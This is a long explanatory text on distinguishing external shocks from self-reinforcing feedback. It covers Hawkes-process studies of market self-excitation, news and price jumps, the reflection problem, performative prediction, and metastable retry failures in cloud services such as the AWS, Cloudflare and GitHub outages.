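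To check this, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data in which *n* was always 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions changed. They analysed the data as Filimonov and Sornette had done. The estimates of *n* were below 1 and rose steadily over the years, much like the published ones. The apparent growth in self-excitation since 1998 could therefore come from faster reactions rather than more of them. Hardiman and colleagues did not settle the claim about the flash crash.

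In their 2013 reply, Filimonov and Sornette argued that fitting long periods and using power-law kernels both raise the estimate of *n*. Real trading contains gaps far longer than a Hawkes process would produce, and the background rate changes many times over two months. A third paper, *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014), accepts both criticisms. It advises against using a single exponential kernel and warns that fits with long-tailed kernels over long periods can be biased.

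Later studies let the background rate vary. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) found that trends and shocks can look like long memory if the model doesn't account for them, and they strongly rejected an *n* of 1. In *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) measured the error from assuming a constant background rate, using the E-mini and the euro-dollar exchange rate. The assumption makes little difference in windows of up to two hours, but it can raise the estimate of *n* by as much as 0.3 in windows that span days.

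The value near 1 is therefore probably too high, and estimates from short windows are more trustworthy on ordinary days. Even with a small average error, these estimates could be far off during a crash, when the background rate may change within minutes. The studies that reject an *n* of 1 also share authors, so they are not fully independent.

Wehrli and colleagues found that *n* also varies within the day. It appears higher when automated trading dominates and there is little news, so an agent should compare a reading with the usual value for that hour.

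No single level of self-excitation signals danger in every market. Jhabli, AlSkaif and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes*, studied Dutch trading in electricity for delivery within hours. About 95% of orders were reactions to earlier orders, both in normal conditions and during the most stressed 25% of the time. That figure was ordinary in this market but stood out in the E-mini on 6 May 2010. Part of the difference may come from what the two studies counted, since many orders never change the mid-price.

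Stress did speed up reactions. The average delay between activity in quarter-hour contracts and its effect on the hourly contract fell from 6.05 seconds to 0.93. An agent in that market would have learned more from the delay than from the total amount of reaction.

Flash crashes also differ from one another. In *Classification of flash crashes using the Hawkes(p,q) framework*, Wehrli and Sornette (2022) allowed both *n* and the background rate to change over time, and found no universal pattern across crashes in shares, bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies. An agent trained to recognise the build-up to the crash of 6 May 2010 could therefore miss the next one.

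### The shape of activity around a jump

Another approach is to examine how activity rises and falls around a single large price change. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, used minute-by-minute data on 300 New York stocks from 2015 through 2019. They counted a one-minute price change as a jump if it was more than about 4.4 times its typical size for that stock and time of day, and they grouped jumps that came close together into clusters.

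A cluster counted as news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after Bloomberg published a story with the company's name or ticker symbol in the title. Marcaccioli and colleagues removed moves that many stocks shared, because general economic news might have caused them. They also removed clusters too close to another in the same stock. That left 106,680 clusters, 1,073 of them news-related.

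After news, prices jumped with almost no build-up. Without news, price movements on average began to grow up to 75 minutes before the jump, and the order book thinned slightly in the last 15 minutes. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a curve in which extra activity is proportional to 1/*t*^*p*, where *t* is the number of minutes before or after the jump.

| | Exponent *p* before the jump | Exponent *p* after the jump |
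|---|---|---|
| News-related | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| No news found | 0.36 | 0.40 |

A larger exponent after the jump means the market calms down faster. Half an hour after a news-related jump, the extra activity is about 10% of what it was after one minute, compared with about 26% after a jump without news. After news, activity fell below its level before the jump, perhaps because the announcement had settled something traders were unsure about.

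The exponents also fit the predictions of a Hawkes process. If the kernel fades as 1/*s*^(1+*θ*) and *n* is close to 1, the predicted exponent is 1 − *θ* after an outside shock and 1 − 2*θ* after a jump that grew out of the system's own activity. With *θ* = 0.3, these are 0.7 and 0.4, very near the measured values. Earlier work had found the same *θ* in YouTube views and Amazon book sales.

The match relies on an *n* near 1, which Wheatley and Wehrli's studies reject, so it is less conclusive than it looks. The model also predicts the same activity before and after a jump without news, but the real activity was clearly stronger afterwards. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that traders may be reacting to price trends as well as to activity, or that news missing from the study's database caused some of these jumps.

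### What an AUC of 0.72 is worth

The average shapes come from thousands of jumps, but an agent has to judge a single jump. Marcaccioli and colleagues therefore fitted the curve to individual clusters with at least two jumps and discarded the poor fits. From each remaining cluster they took the two exponents and a measure of asymmetry, which compares activity before and after the jump. They then used these three numbers in a standard statistical model to estimate how likely the cluster was to be news-related.

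They trained the model on a random 80% of the clusters, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average AUC (area under the curve) on the test clusters was 0.72. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher news score to a randomly chosen news-related cluster than to a randomly chosen cluster without news. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of the model's answers are right, because the AUC ignores how common each kind of cluster is.

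Only 321 of the 5,782 clusters that the researchers could fit were linked to news, a base rate of 5.6%. Suppose that a detector with roughly this AUC flags 70% of the news-related clusters (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 65% of the others (its specificity).

| | Linked to news | No news found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's answer: news | 225 | 1,911 | 2,136 |
| Detector's answer: no news | 96 | 3,550 | 3,646 |
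| Total | 321 | 5,461 | 5,782 |

When the detector labels a cluster "news", it is right in 225 of 2,136 cases, or about one in ten. For half of those labels to be right at the same sensitivity, it would have to mislabel only about 4% of the clusters without news, instead of 35%. Its "no news" labels are right 97% of the time, but labeling every cluster "no news" would be right 94% of the time.

The detector is more useful when the agent starts out unsure. In this example, the detector is twice as likely to answer "news" after real news as without it, so that answer doubles the odds that something happened. If an unconfirmed headline has already led the agent to believe there is a 50% chance that something happened, an abrupt jump would raise that to 67%.

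But an abrupt jump cannot show that the headline is true, because a false report such as the AP message of 2013 surprises the market in the same way.

A live agent would also do worse than the published figure, because the exponent after the jump and the measure of asymmetry both require data from after the jump, when much of the chance to act has gone. At the moment of the jump, the agent has only the build-up, which is noisy in any single case. A leak or a scheduled announcement can also cause a build-up before real news.

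The test was also fairly generous, because a random split puts jumps from the same months into both the training and the test data. The results therefore don't show how well the model would work in a later year. The researchers could fit only 55% of the clusters with two or more jumps, so an agent using the method would often get no answer.

### Sorting jumps without using news labels

In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) used neither the curve fitting nor the news labels. A wavelet is a short wave-shaped template. Comparing it with a series of price changes measures how much the series varies around a given moment, and stretching the template measures variation over longer periods. Aubrun and colleagues made these comparisons for the hour before and the hour after each jump, which gave 42 numbers per jump. They then looked for the combinations of those numbers that varied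 most across jumps.

Their data covered 37,452 jumps in 301 US stocks from 2015 to 2022. The most important combination measured whether activity was stronger before or after the jump, and this result supports the earlier work. Some jumps had most of their activity afterwards, as happens with surprise news, and others had similar activity on both sides. A third group had most of its activity beforehand, which the researchers had not expected. These jumps may have come from cascades that traders quickly recognised and stopped following, or from announcements that traders had prepared for and then found unimportant.

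Another combination measured whether the price turned back after the jump. The price tended to turn back in every group except the jumps with the strongest signs of a surprise. An agent would expect this if surprises more often change fundamental value and reactions more often push the price away from it.

However, the labels and the shapes disagreed widely. Only about 4.3% of the jumps came within three minutes of a news item, yet roughly half had more activity after the jump than before. One reason is that this study included industry-wide jumps, which Marcaccioli and colleagues had left out. Aubrun and colleagues suggest that a sudden move in one company's shares can act as news for its competitors. A reaction cascade in one share would then surprise traders in the others, and the resulting jump would have the shape of an outside shock. An agent that watched only one share could easily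 mistake the cascade for an outside shock. Telling such contagion apart from a cause common to all the companies requires other methods.

### Whether most jumps really have no news

The base rate in the detector example depends on the claim that news accompanies very few jumps. Bouchaud (2026) restates this claim in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, writing that a large fraction of big price moves have no identifiable public news behind them. Other researchers, who studied a different set of jumps, have traced nearly all of them to news.

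| Study | Jumps | News | Share linked to news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcaccioli and colleagues | One-minute moves in single stocks, in trading hours | Bloomberg stories that name the company in the title | 1% |
| Aubrun and colleagues | One-minute moves in single stocks, 10:30 to 3:00, including shared moves | Company news and major US announcements | About 4.3% |
| Songrun He | Moves of at least 0.5% in the whole US market, day and night | Any Dow Jones headline within the same 15 minutes | Over 95% |

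*Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (Songrun He, 2025) covers 1997 to 2020 and uses a language model to find the headline behind each jump. Only about 30% of the jumps happened during trading hours. Much economic data comes out before the US market opens, and foreign news often arrives overnight, so a study limited to the trading day leaves out many of the jumps with the clearest causes.

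The 95% may be too high. The prompt gave the language model the size and direction of the market move, listed the headlines from that interval, and asked which was the likely cause. There could be hundreds of headlines, so one would often seem plausible by chance. The model could answer that none fitted, but a stronger check would give it headlines from quiet periods, describe an invented jump, and count how often it still named a cause.

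Some of the model's attributions have better support, since about 68% of the jumps it attributed to US economic data coincided with a scheduled release. But the largest category, a third of all jumps, was spillovers from foreign markets. A headline about falling shares in Asia may itself describe traders reacting to one another, so a jump linked to news is not always linked to an external event.

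Company news also comes out mostly when the exchange is closed. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) covers 50 heavily traded US stocks over 12 years, including trading after hours, when most companies announce their earnings. Prices jumped in more than 90% of after-hours sessions with an earnings announcement, compared with 3.67% of other after-hours sessions and 2.95% of regular sessions.

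This finding is compatible with Bouchaud's claim. Suppose a company announces earnings on four evenings in a year of 252 trading days. At those rates, its stock would jump in about 20 sessions, fewer than four of them after an earnings announcement. It is therefore possible for news to nearly always cause a jump even though most jumps have other causes. Aït-Sahalia, Li and Li (2024), in *So Many Jumps, So Few News*, found this combination using a machine-readable news service. Most relevant news quickly led to jumps, but the vast majority of jumps had no public news to explain them.

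The definition of a jump matters as much as the choice of news. Marcaccioli and colleagues found on average more than 130 clusters a year in each stock, while Christensen and colleagues found jumps in only about seven regular sessions a year. A method that counts so many smaller moves will find that few of them have news. An agent that sets off an alarm only for extreme moves should therefore calculate its base rate from past alarms of the same kind, in its own market and at the same hours, rather than borrow a rate of 1% or 5.6%.

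Even a perfect news database would leave out private causes. Bouchaud replies that if the news is hidden, what matters is the state of the market, such as its liquidity and debt, because that determines how far a small disturbance spreads. He adds that a trader with secret information has every reason to avoid making the price jump.

The second reply holds for a trader who can wait, but not for a forced seller or a selling program with no price limit, such as Waddell & Reed's. A price fall without a headline can therefore still have begun with an external event.

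## Separating a shared cause from mutual reaction

Suppose ten funds sell the drug company's shares on the same afternoon, and an agent knows who sold, when and how much. The funds may have sold because they watch one another, or because each learned that the regulator had rejected the drug. Economists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found that a researcher cannot tell from data on behaviour whether a group's average influences its members without already knowing how the groups are made up. A trading agent would therefore need to know which traders watch which others.

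The name "reflection problem" comes from an analogy that Manski (2006) explained in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Watching for longer does not help; the observer has to know something about optics. Similarly, an agent has to know something about where other agents get their information to tell whether they are responding to a shared cause or to each other.

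A shared cause need not be an event, since correlated errors can also make agents sell together.

### The same sales from a small shock and a large one

Let each agent's sales be

*aᵢ* = *bā* + *s* + *eᵢ*,

where *ā* is the group's average sales, *b* is how strongly each agent responds to that average, *s* is a shock that hits every agent, and *eᵢ* is private noise. In a large group the noise nearly cancels out, so averaging gives *ā* = *bā* + *s*, or

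*ā* = *s* / (1 − *b*).

If the shock alone would make each agent sell 1 unit and *b* is 0.8, each agent ends up selling 5 units. Each agent also sells 5 units if the shock alone would make it sell 5 and *b* is 0.

Looking at individual agents does not separate a shared cause from mutual reaction, because each agent differs from the average only by its private noise, whatever *b* is. A longer record does not help either. Average sales with a variance of 25 could come from shocks with a variance of 25 and no reactions, or from shocks with a variance of 1 and a *b* of 0.8.

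The difference matters when conditions change. If an exchange hid the agents' sales from one another, *b* would drop to 0. Average sales would then fall from 5 units to 1 if reactions had enlarged a small shock, but would stay at 5 if the shock itself had been large. Manski (1991), the working-paper version of the 1993 article, gives a similar example about schools, in which two models fit existing data equally well but predict different results from a reform.

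An agent that cannot measure *b* may still be able to put bounds on it. If experience suggests that *b* is between 0.3 and 0.8, average sales of 5 units imply a shock of between 1 and 3.5 units. An agent that would sell after any shock above 0.8 units does not need a more exact answer. Manski's lecture recommends reporting such ranges instead of adding doubtful assumptions to get a single number.

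### Scheduled news and comparison markets

Governments schedule the release of many economic figures in advance, so traders' reactions cannot have caused the release. Suppose half the agents read the release and the other half see only the trading that follows. Average sales can again be the same for a small shock and a large one, but the two halves behave differently.

| | Shock of 1, *b* = 0.8 | Shock of 5, *b* = 0 |
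|---|---|---|
| Average sales of all agents | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agents that read the release | 3 | 5 |
| Agents that see only trading | 2 | 0 |

Agents that have not read the release can respond only to the others, so dividing their sales by the average gives *b* (2/2.5 = 0.8). This works only if they do not hear the news some other way and nothing else happens at the same time. A second shock that hit everyone would add to their sales and make *b* look too high. The estimate may also not apply to unscheduled news, because traders prepare for scheduled releases.

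An agent can also check a market that the event would affect but the agents do not trade in. Suppose gas futures jump by 6%. If a storm has shut a pipeline, buyers who need gas that day should also pay more for physical delivery. If the physical price rises by only 2%, an agent might attribute the other 4% to reactions among futures traders. This estimate holds only if the storm affects both prices equally and futures trading does not affect the physical price. The second condition often fails because sellers of physical gas can see the futures price. In 2010 arbitrageurs spread selling from the E-mini to shares within milliseconds, so a share index would have been a useless comparison for the E-mini.

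### Why "A came before B" is weak evidence

Known transmission delays can rule out a reaction. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to the New Jersey data centres that host US stock exchanges. If a program sells in Chicago and another sells in New Jersey 1 millisecond later by accurate clocks, the second sale cannot be a response to the first. The two sales either share a cause or happened close together by chance.

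A longer gap between two sales does not show that the first caused the second. Suppose a news feed reaches program A in 1 millisecond and program B in 5, and both respond to bad news equally fast. B will sell 4 milliseconds after A every time, even if it receives no data on A's trades. A's sales will predict B's almost perfectly, and more data will only make the pattern look more convincing. A better test is to check whether B still sold after bad news when A was offline. If it did, it was following the feed.

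Replacing the group's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour has the same weakness. Suppose nobody reacts to anybody, but each minute's shock carries over 80% of the previous minute's. Average sales in one minute will then predict sales in the next with a coefficient of 0.8, which looks exactly like a *b* of 0.8. Manski warned in 1991 that models with time lags do not automatically solve the reflection problem, because researchers have to assume the timing. Some of the studies he reviewed assumed that people respond to their contemporaries, while others assumed a lag of a few years or a generation.

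### Separating orders from prices in the E-mini

Orders move prices and price changes prompt new orders, often within the same second. Takahashi (2025), in *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances*, separated the two effects using second-by-second E-mini data from 1,490 trading days between 2008 and 2013. For each second, the study measures the change in the mid-price and the order-flow imbalance, which is roughly the buying interest that traders added at the best prices minus the selling interest. Apart from the influence of earlier seconds, the model is

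price change = *b*₁ × imbalance + price shock

imbalance = *b*₂ × price change + order shock.

The data provide three quantities: the variance of each series and their covariance, which measures how they move together. But there are four unknowns: *b*₁, *b*₂ and the variances of the two shocks.

Changes in variance supply the missing information. If order shocks become larger for five minutes while everything else in the model stays the same, any extra joint movement must have started with orders. If the variance of the imbalance rises by 1 and the covariance by 0.8, *b*₁ is 0.8. Takahashi divided every 15 minutes into three five-minute periods, which gave nine equations for eight unknowns.

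On average, 1,000 contracts of extra net buying interest raised the price by 0.83 basis points within the same second. A price rise of 1 basis point increased net buying interest by about 300 contracts. The effect of orders on prices was statistically significant in 64% of the intervals, and the effect of prices on orders in 71%.

Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate of about 0.25 for *g*, the strength of feedback within one second in the formula *x*/(1 − *g*). Feedback of that strength enlarges a price shock by about a third. The medians give a *g* of about 0.14, which enlarges it by 16%. Prices also tended to move back in the next second, so an initial shock of 1 basis point left a lasting change of only 0.84 basis points on average. Feedback in the E-mini was therefore real but short-lived in ordinary conditions.

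The result depends on the length of the interval, since a minute leaves more time for reactions than a second. Takahashi compares the result with a 2011 study by Deuskar and Johnson, who used one-minute data and found that orders responded to prices almost twice as strongly (0.55 against 0.30).

Takahashi also examined eight regular US economic reports, most of which came out at 10:00 Eastern time. Around the releases, *b*₁ rose by up to 0.13 and *b*₂ fell by up to 0.08, after allowing for other measures of market activity. Applying these changes to the averages would lower *g* from 0.25 to about 0.21. The order book became thinner, but traders also responded less to price changes, so feedback did not get stronger. An agent should not assume the same after an unexpected fall, when traders have had no chance to step back beforehand.

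The estimates around news are also the least reliable. The method assumes that price shocks and order shocks are unrelated, but a news report can make market makers move their quotes and investors send orders in the same second. The model cannot represent this shared cause. The method also treats *b*₁ and *b*₂ as constant for 15 minutes, but the steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted less than five. An agent could use the method to learn how a market normally behaves, but not to diagnose a crash in progress.

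### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts when people act on it. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this *performative prediction*, and their 2020 paper of that name brought the idea into machine learning.

Suppose a model forecasts how far a share will fall, and real news justifies a fall of 1%. Clients sell on the forecast, which pushes the price down by a further 0.8% for every 1% the model predicts. A forecast of 1% therefore leads to a fall of 1.8%. The owner retrains the model on this result, so the next time similar news appears, it forecasts 1.8% and the share falls by 2.44%. With each further round of retraining, the forecast and the actual fall both grow, approaching 5%.

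At that point the model is exactly right every time, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They derive the same formula for a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Retraining settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*), where *μ* is the coin's own bias and *ε* is the influence of the forecast.

The model's forecast caused four-fifths of the 5% fall, but the model has learned that this kind of news comes before a fall of that size. Anyone who uses the model to explain the fall will therefore attribute all of it to the news. Checking the model's accuracy won't reveal this error. An agent that consults such a model could mistake the model's own effect on the market for evidence of a serious event.

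Rewarding accuracy can make the problem worse. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time without a forecast (*μ* = 0.1), and *ε* is 0.3. A forecast of about 64% is stable, because heads then comes up about 64% of the time. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 75%, which raises the true chance to only 67.5%. The forecaster scores better by exaggerating, because this makes the coin more predictable.

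Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts, no matter how the forecasts affect the outcome. When forecasts are calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecaster predicted the outcomes well without influencing them.

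Calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster that stays very close to 50% can be almost perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell which events will happen. One that always forecasts 0% will be right 99% of the time, because that forecast makes the true chance 1%.

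Most research in this field does not try to find causes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes its goal as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. Such a model can still attribute a price drop to the wrong cause.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when past data can reveal a forecast's effect. If a model always gives the same forecast for the same news, the data never show what would have happened after the same news with a different forecast. In general, no amount of data can then separate the effect of the news from the effect of the forecast. Adding some randomness to the forecasts makes it possible to separate them.

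If clients receive only the word "sell" or "hold", the owner can also compare cases just above and just below the cut-off between the two. This assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, and without further assumptions the result applies only near it. Both methods require the owner to keep a record of every forecast, which many datasets of prices and news lack.

Meng and Chen tried to estimate this kind of feedback for the whole market in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026). Their model multiplies losses by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* combines the spread of AI, the similarity of AI systems' signals, the effect of their predictions and market depth. Using US investment managers' holdings from 2013 to 2024, they estimated that *r* was between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger.

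These figures are only as reliable as their assumptions. Meng and Chen inferred the strength of feedback from how long prices stayed away from fundamental value, but a slow-moving shared cause would have the same effect. They estimated the spread of AI from how similar managers' holdings had become, so similarity that arose for other reasons could be counted as AI use. They acknowledge that any feedback model leads to a multiplier of this form, and that a direct causal estimate needs an outside event that interrupts AI predictions. They cite a 2025 study that used one such event, Italy's ban on ChatGPT, as a natural experiment.

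### Allowing for the agent's own effect

An agent can create a small interruption of its own by varying its orders at random, for example by tossing a coin. Market news cannot influence the toss, so any average difference between what follows heads and what follows tails must come from the agent's action. Suppose 100 agents behave as in the linear model, and one of them sells an extra unit whenever its coin lands heads. That sale directly raises the group's average by 0.01. If the average rises by 0.05 after heads, the other agents' reactions must have added the remaining 0.04, so *b* is 0.8.

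This assumes that agents respond to a small sale as they do to a large one, only less strongly. Stop-loss orders break that assumption, because a small sale may not trigger them at all.

An agent would also need roughly 8,000 trials to distinguish the effect of its own orders from chance, since an order for 50 contracts would move the E-mini's mid-price by about 0.04 basis points, while the price typically moves by about 0.9 basis points in a second. It would have to run the trials in calm conditions, because a random sale during a crisis could push the price down to other traders' stop-loss orders. The result might therefore not hold in a crisis. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give similar reasons why an operator might refuse to randomise, including harm to users and a less valuable product.

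Even without an experiment, an agent should subtract its own price impact before treating a fall as news. Suppose it has sold 2,000 E-mini contracts and the price has fallen by 4 basis points. Takahashi's median estimate is that an order-flow shock of 1,000 contracts eventually moves the price by 0.82 basis points. At that rate, the agent's sale caused about 1.6 basis points of the fall, leaving 2.4 unexplained. But in 5% of the intervals the estimate was above 4.1 basis points per 1,000 contracts, enough for the agent's sale to explain the whole fall. The agent should therefore adjust the estimate to current conditions, especially the depth of the order book.

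Copies of an agent create a harder problem. Suppose 200 agents run on the same model and each sells 10 contracts in the same minute. Together they sell 2,000 contracts and lower the price by about 1.6 basis points. Each agent subtracts the effect of its own 10 contracts, less than a hundredth of a basis point, and treats the rest of the fall as evidence that other traders know something. If that leads all 200 to sell again, they are reacting to their own decision. An agent cannot subtract the right amount without knowing how many copies are trading, but a broker or developer that runs all of them could add up their orders and give each one the total.

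## The same task in computer networks and power grids

Operators of computer services must make the same judgement as traders, but they can often get better evidence. Suppose requests to a website suddenly triple. The site may have three times as many visitors, or the usual visitors' software may be automatically repeating requests that the site failed to answer, as most programs do. Engineers call these repeated requests retries. If the extra requests come from new visitors, the operator needs more servers. If they are retries, extra servers may help, but the operator mainly needs to stop the repetition.

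### How one request becomes 27

Suppose a shopping app calls a web server, the web server calls a payment service, and the payment service queries a database. The app, the server and the payment service each try up to three times before giving up. If the database is down, the payment service queries it three times for every call it receives. The web server calls the payment service three times, which makes nine queries, and the app contacts the web server three times, so one customer pressing one button causes 27 queries.

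On a normal day the same rules add almost nothing. If each query fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of queries per customer request is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶ = (1 − *p*²⁷) / (1 − *p*).

| Chance that a query fails | Average queries per customer request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

This is the same sum that gives *x*/(1 − *g*), the formula for a falling price, except that *p* replaces *g* and the sum stops after 27 terms. Like *g*, *p* rises under stress. Retries add to the load on the database, and an overloaded database fails more often, which raises *p* and leads to more retries.

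### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a common framework for these failures, which engineers had been calling retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A service receives 700 requests a second and can handle 1,000. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests fail and clients retry, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load is still 1,400, so anyone who then looks for the cause will find nothing wrong except the load.

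Retries do this much damage because the server wastes work on them. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 messages per time step while clients send 30 new requests. A client that gets no answer resends its request every four steps.

With those settings, the server can have about 140 messages waiting (four steps' work) before new requests wait long enough to trigger retries. Suppose a surge raises new requests to 50 per step. If it lasts five steps, the queue reaches 75, no client waits long enough to retry, and the server clears the backlog about 15 steps after the surge ends. If it lasts 15 steps, the queue passes 140 and clients send second copies. When the surge ends, new requests fall back to 30 per step, but each one arrives at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more messages per step and can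 handle only 35. It spends much of its time answering copies of requests it has already served, the queue grows, and clients send third and fourth copies.

The system can serve 30 requests per step before the long surge but cannot serve the same load after it. Companies accept this risk because avoiding it is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

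Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Most of the outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers directly reduced the load in over 55%. These shares may overstate how common both are in metastable failures, because the researchers used retries and deliberate load reduction as signs that a failure was metastable. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

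### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes a metastable failure in enough detail for readers to separate the trigger from the reaction.

The trigger was a fault in the automation that publishes network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program, running late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second program then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, nothing could make a new connection to the database through its public address. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

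Another system, which manages the physical servers that AWS rents out, did not recover. Before it can start anything new on a server, it must hold a current lease, a time-limited record that the server is under its control. Many leases had expired during the database outage. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that each attempt timed out and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the manager had leases on every server.

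The database fault had lasted just over two and a half hours, and the lease problem went on for another three. During that time, customers who tried to start new machines received the error "insufficient capacity". The servers existed, but their manager had no lease on them. A program could easily have taken the error as a sign of surging demand.

Metastable failures can appear as repeated swings in capacity as well as full queues. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell. Something similar happened later in the AWS outage, when a program that checks whether equipment is working tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. It took healthy equipment out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. This extra activity slowed the checks, and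 the delays led to more removals. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by switching off automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can lose this way.

### When operators could not tell retries from demand

Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, faced the classification problem during an outage on 12 September 2025. A bug in the customer dashboard made each page send the same request many times instead of once, and the service that handled those requests became overwhelmed at 17:57 UTC. The engineers saw the rise in requests immediately but found it difficult to tell which were retries (Cloudflare, 2025).

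Cloudflare's engineers added computing resources, which restored most other functions but not the dashboard. At 18:58 they released a change based on a mistaken theory about the remaining errors, and it made the outage worse. They reversed it at 19:12, and the dashboard recovered. Cloudflare concluded that knowing the requests were mostly new would have pointed its engineers to a loop in the dashboard. It is adding a label that marks each request as new or a retry.

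Most of the surge came from neither extra customers nor retries, so the label alone would not have identified the cause. An agent that assumed new requests meant new customers would have been wrong.

An incident at GitHub, which hosts software projects, involved both real demand and retries on 17 August 2026. Traffic reached a new peak, and one data centre's load balancers could not cope. A bug in client software then sent far too many retries to a service that checks users' identities. An agent that had to choose between "real demand" and "retries" would have missed part of the problem. GitHub (2026) reports "broad and immediate recovery" after engineers shut down the load-balancing programs on the saturated machines and blocked the requests that were setting off retries. The incident still lasted more than seven and a half hours.

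Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* traces the retries to a widely used code editor. It also reports that GitHub's system for adding capacity monitored the main service, while the limit was in a helper program beside it. Waddell & Reed's selling program had a similar flaw in 2010 because it used trading volume to measure liquidity.

Retries can also hide a real fault. In August 2025, connections between GitHub's load balancers and its search computers began to fail intermittently. GitHub (2025) found that retries masked the failures at first, but queued retries later overwhelmed the load balancers. An agent that counted only final failures would have received no warning during the first stage. The number of attempts per successful request would have been a better signal.

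### Remedies, from the client to the server

A client can attach a random identifier to each new request and reuse it for every retry. If the server has already completed that request, it returns the earlier result instead of doing the work again, which also prevents a customer from paying twice. A second field can hold the attempt number. Each service has to pass the identifier on to the next, because if the payment service creates a new one for each query, the database will count 27 separate requests.

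Identifiers let the receiver count how many different things clients have asked for. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 requests a minute, one from each of 1,000 users, and the rate rises to 3,000.

| Requests | Different request identifiers | Different users | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | More users |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Retries |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | A loop in the client, as at Cloudflare |

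In the second row, two-thirds of the requests are reactions to earlier failures. The operator can count these, but researchers who study trading have to estimate the share of reactions from the timing of events, and they disagree widely about the result.

The client should also limit its retries. A cap of three attempts per request is not enough, because it still allows 27 queries in the earlier example, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that metastable failure can occur even with a finite number of retries. A retry budget limits total retries to a share of traffic. If each layer may send retries equal to at most 10% of the requests it receives, three layers can raise the load by at most a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33. Individual requests fail sooner, but the database has a chance to recover. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* says the company is applying retry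 limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts across its services.

Next, the client should wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that growing delays removed the failure in their simulation. The delays also need some randomness. If a server refuses 10,000 clients at the same moment and each waits exactly four seconds, all 10,000 return together. If each waits a random time of up to eight seconds, about 1,250 return per second. According to Google's incident report on a June 2025 outage, reposted by the software company Ventrata, restarted programs overloaded a database they all depended on because they lacked randomised, growing delays. In one large region, full recovery took up to about two hours and 40 minutes.

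Long delays can leave a client waiting after the service has recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to change the order in which the server handles requests. If it handles original requests before retries, the 30 new requests per step always fit within its capacity of 35. They get prompt answers and produce no more retries, and the server uses its spare capacity to clear the old retries. This works only if the server can tell original requests from retries.

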